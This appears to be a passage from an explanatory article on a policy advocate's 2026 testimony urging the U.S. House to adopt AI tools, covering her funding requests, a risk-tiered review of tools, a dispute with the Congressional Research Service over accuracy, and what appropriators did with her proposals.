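Subcommittee chair Stephanie Bice asked Wilson which lessons from abroad Congress was best placed to adopt, according to hearing highlights published by the Committee on House Administration. Wilson said many legislatures were using AI to digitize documents and improve their websites, but Congress already had those basics and could experiment with more ambitious uses. She added that legislatures with a tiered approval system could test and adopt low-risk tools more quickly.

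Bice also asked how a chatbot could give accurate answers that suited each office, since she and Norma Torres, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, might disagree on an issue. Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, recommended starting with chatbots for staff, so that a person still answers the constituent. Noveck's approach is more cautious than Wilson's idea of a chatbot on a member's website that could direct someone with a lost passport to the right form and caseworker. In the published highlights, no member commits to any of Wilson's three requests.

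### The money she asked for in March 2026

Three months later, Wilson asked the House appropriations subcommittee that funds Congress for $2.15 million in fiscal 2027 to pay for her ideas. That is about a tenth of one percent of the House's own budget.

Nearly half of this, $1 million, was for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. This independent, nonpartisan House office would help members' offices and committees use approved AI tools. Its six staff would run training and office hours, contact offices that hadn't asked for help, and write practical guides. Wilson modeled it on the House's Whistleblower Ombuds, another small office that the House created to fill a specific gap.

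She argued that the existing help was insufficient because staff in her training sessions were still confused and the CAO's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding. She compared the need for C-TECH with the shortages of expertise that led Congress to create the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Congressional Budget Office and the Government Accountability Office. C-TECH would be far smaller than any of those agencies, and it would teach staff to use AI, not do research for them.

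Another $650,000 would pay for one-year AI trials at eight support offices and agencies:

| Office or agency | Main work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Estimates what bills would cost | $250,000 |
| Congressional Research Service | Does policy research for members | $100,000 |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | Estimates the effects of tax bills | $50,000 |
| Office of the House Legislative Counsel | Drafts bills | $50,000 |
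| Office of the Law Revision Counsel | Organizes federal law into a code | $50,000 |
| Architect of the Capitol | Maintains the buildings and grounds | $50,000 |
| House Sergeant at Arms | Handles security | $50,000 |
| Clerk of the House | Keeps the House's records | $50,000 |

Each trial would compare at least two products, to avoid committing to one vendor too early. Subject experts would lead the trials, because Wilson thinks their support decides whether anyone uses a tool afterward. She left out the Government Accountability Office because it already has an innovation lab. She didn't explain why the Congressional Budget Office should get more than a third of the money.

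### Sorting tools by risk

The last $500,000 would go to House Information Resources, the CAO's technology arm, to hire more reviewers and stop giving every tool the same assessment. Under Wilson's plan, reviewers would first judge how risky a tool was. Minor updates to approved products would get a short review, as would tools with a good security record in comparable government bodies. Tools that needed sensitive information about members or constituents would still get the full review.

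The House has good reasons to be careful. In the first half of 2026, its security team dealt with five major incidents and 163 other notable events, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer. Members' offices also hold sensitive personal information. In the same six months, constituents submitted more than 135,000 digital forms allowing an office to discuss their private affairs with a federal agency, such as the tax or immigration authorities. A poorly protected AI tool in one office could expose some of this information.

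Other witnesses in the same round of appropriations testimony emphasized this danger more. Three of them jointly asked for steady funding to protect staff devices and accounts from cyberattack, according to the American Governance Institute's collection *Legislative branch appropriations documents*. One of the three was from the R Street Institute, where Wilson used to work.

Wilson replies that delay doesn't make the House safer, and that reviewers could spend more time on dangerous tools if they spent less on harmless ones. This seems right for small updates, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the risk depends partly on what people type into it. A writing assistant may look low-risk until an aide pastes in a constituent's medical history. So the House would need rules about what staff may enter, as well as a way to sort tools by risk.

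The fast route might also cover fewer new products than Wilson hopes. The CAO's security staff rated 90% of the cloud and AI products they reviewed and the House approved in the first half of 2026 as moderate risk and 1% as high risk, which leaves at most 9% as low risk. If the House sorted tools by the same ratings, most of the time saved would need to come from updates, or from moderate-risk products that other governments already use.

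### How accurate does AI need to be?

Wilson's sharpest disagreement was with the Library of Congress, which includes CRS. On March 6, the acting Librarian, Robert Newlen, asked the same subcommittee for $5.4 million for an AI platform on which CRS could train models with confidential congressional data. According to Wilson, he also said CRS couldn't risk a single invented fact or bad citation, and that the Library was therefore approaching AI "very cautiously".

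Wilson replied that no AI system can meet a standard of perfect accuracy, so the Library would buy an expensive platform and then not use it. She pointed out that CRS had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of bills to summarize. She also opposed custom models built under long contracts, because commercial models improve so quickly that a custom one would be out of date on delivery.

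She probably overstates the Library's standard when she describes it as "100 percent accuracy or nothing." Newlen was asking for money to use AI, and he could reasonably want finished CRS work to be free of errors while accepting mistakes in a first draft. Members rely on CRS because they can usually trust its work without checking it. An error in one of its bill summaries could mislead many offices at once.

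Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, said at a House Administration hearing in late June that AI-written bill summaries had met the service's accuracy standards only about 3% of the time, according to a summary of the hearing by Govly (2026). That is a strong argument against publishing AI summaries without human review, but a weaker one against using AI for drafts, because a summary with one wrong phrase might fail the same test as one that invents a section of the bill.

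The effect on the backlog depends more on whether an analyst can correct an AI draft faster than write a summary from scratch. Wilson gave no figures on this, and the 3% rate doesn't measure it. A small trial of the kind she proposed for CRS could, for far less than $5.4 million.

The two sides may also be closer on custom models than her testimony suggests. CRS wanted $1.6 million for AI work in fiscal 2027, according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI*. It planned to build tools for its analysts' daily work first and to train a custom model only if the Library paid for one.

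### What happened to her requests?

House appropriators took up her idea of sorting tools by risk but didn't fund C-TECH. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the draft report for the committee's May 20 vote, would give the CAO 180 days after the bill becomes law to send two House committees a plan for reviewing tools in tiers. The plan would have to include faster routes for low-risk tools and for updates to approved ones, a target time for each tier, and any organizational changes needed to meet those times.

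The CAO would also have to plan how to publish the House's technology requirements, purchasing guidelines and submission process. Wilson had listed the same items in the same order in March, so her testimony is a likely source, though the committee didn't credit any witness. Still, the committee asked for a plan for "potentially implementing" the tiers, so the CAO could comply without changing how reviews work.

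The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 28, but by July 30 neither the full House nor the Senate had voted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The CAO's 180 days would start only when the bill became law.

Wilson had less success getting funding. The House Appropriations Committee didn't include C-TECH in its list of House offices to fund, although the Whistleblower Ombuds, the office she modeled it on, would get $1.25 million. The CAO would get about $4.6 million more than in 2026, but the committee didn't set aside any of it for faster reviews. It also didn't set aside money for the trials she proposed at the Congressional Budget Office, the Joint Committee on Taxation and the four House offices on her list. It did encourage agencies to work together on AI and asked for progress updates twice a year.

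The budget was tight for shared services generally. The committee kept the House's modernization fund at $4 million, although the House had requested $10 million and another POPVOX Foundation witness had supported that amount. It added $50 million to members' office allowances. Members could spend some of that on AI tools or training, but each office would decide for itself, which is the fragmented approach Wilson has criticized.

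### What the House allows now

Wilson told Tews that the House's approved chatbots are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and that Copilot is available across the institution. A House AI policy from September 2024 set out how members can submit other tools for approval.

In June, the CAO gave all House staff a secure AI chatbot after a successful pilot, though its report doesn't name the product. The House AI Center also helped with recommendations for 15 AI services in the first half of the year, and was building a sandbox where offices could try more advanced uses. Wilson had asked for sandboxes in December, but the CAO hasn't said whether her testimony influenced this one.

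The center also provides much of the support Wilson wanted from C-TECH. It trains staff according to their jobs, visits whole offices and reviews their AI policies. That makes a separate office harder to justify than it was in March. C-TECH would still be independent of the organization that approves the tools, so its staff might find it easier to report confusing rules or slow reviews. It would also have six people assigned to the work, while the CAO hasn't published the size of its AI team.

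Wilson doesn't appear to have testified to Congress since March. Her request about the next CAO was unresolved that summer, when Anne Dressendorfer Binsted signed the organization's report as acting CAO.
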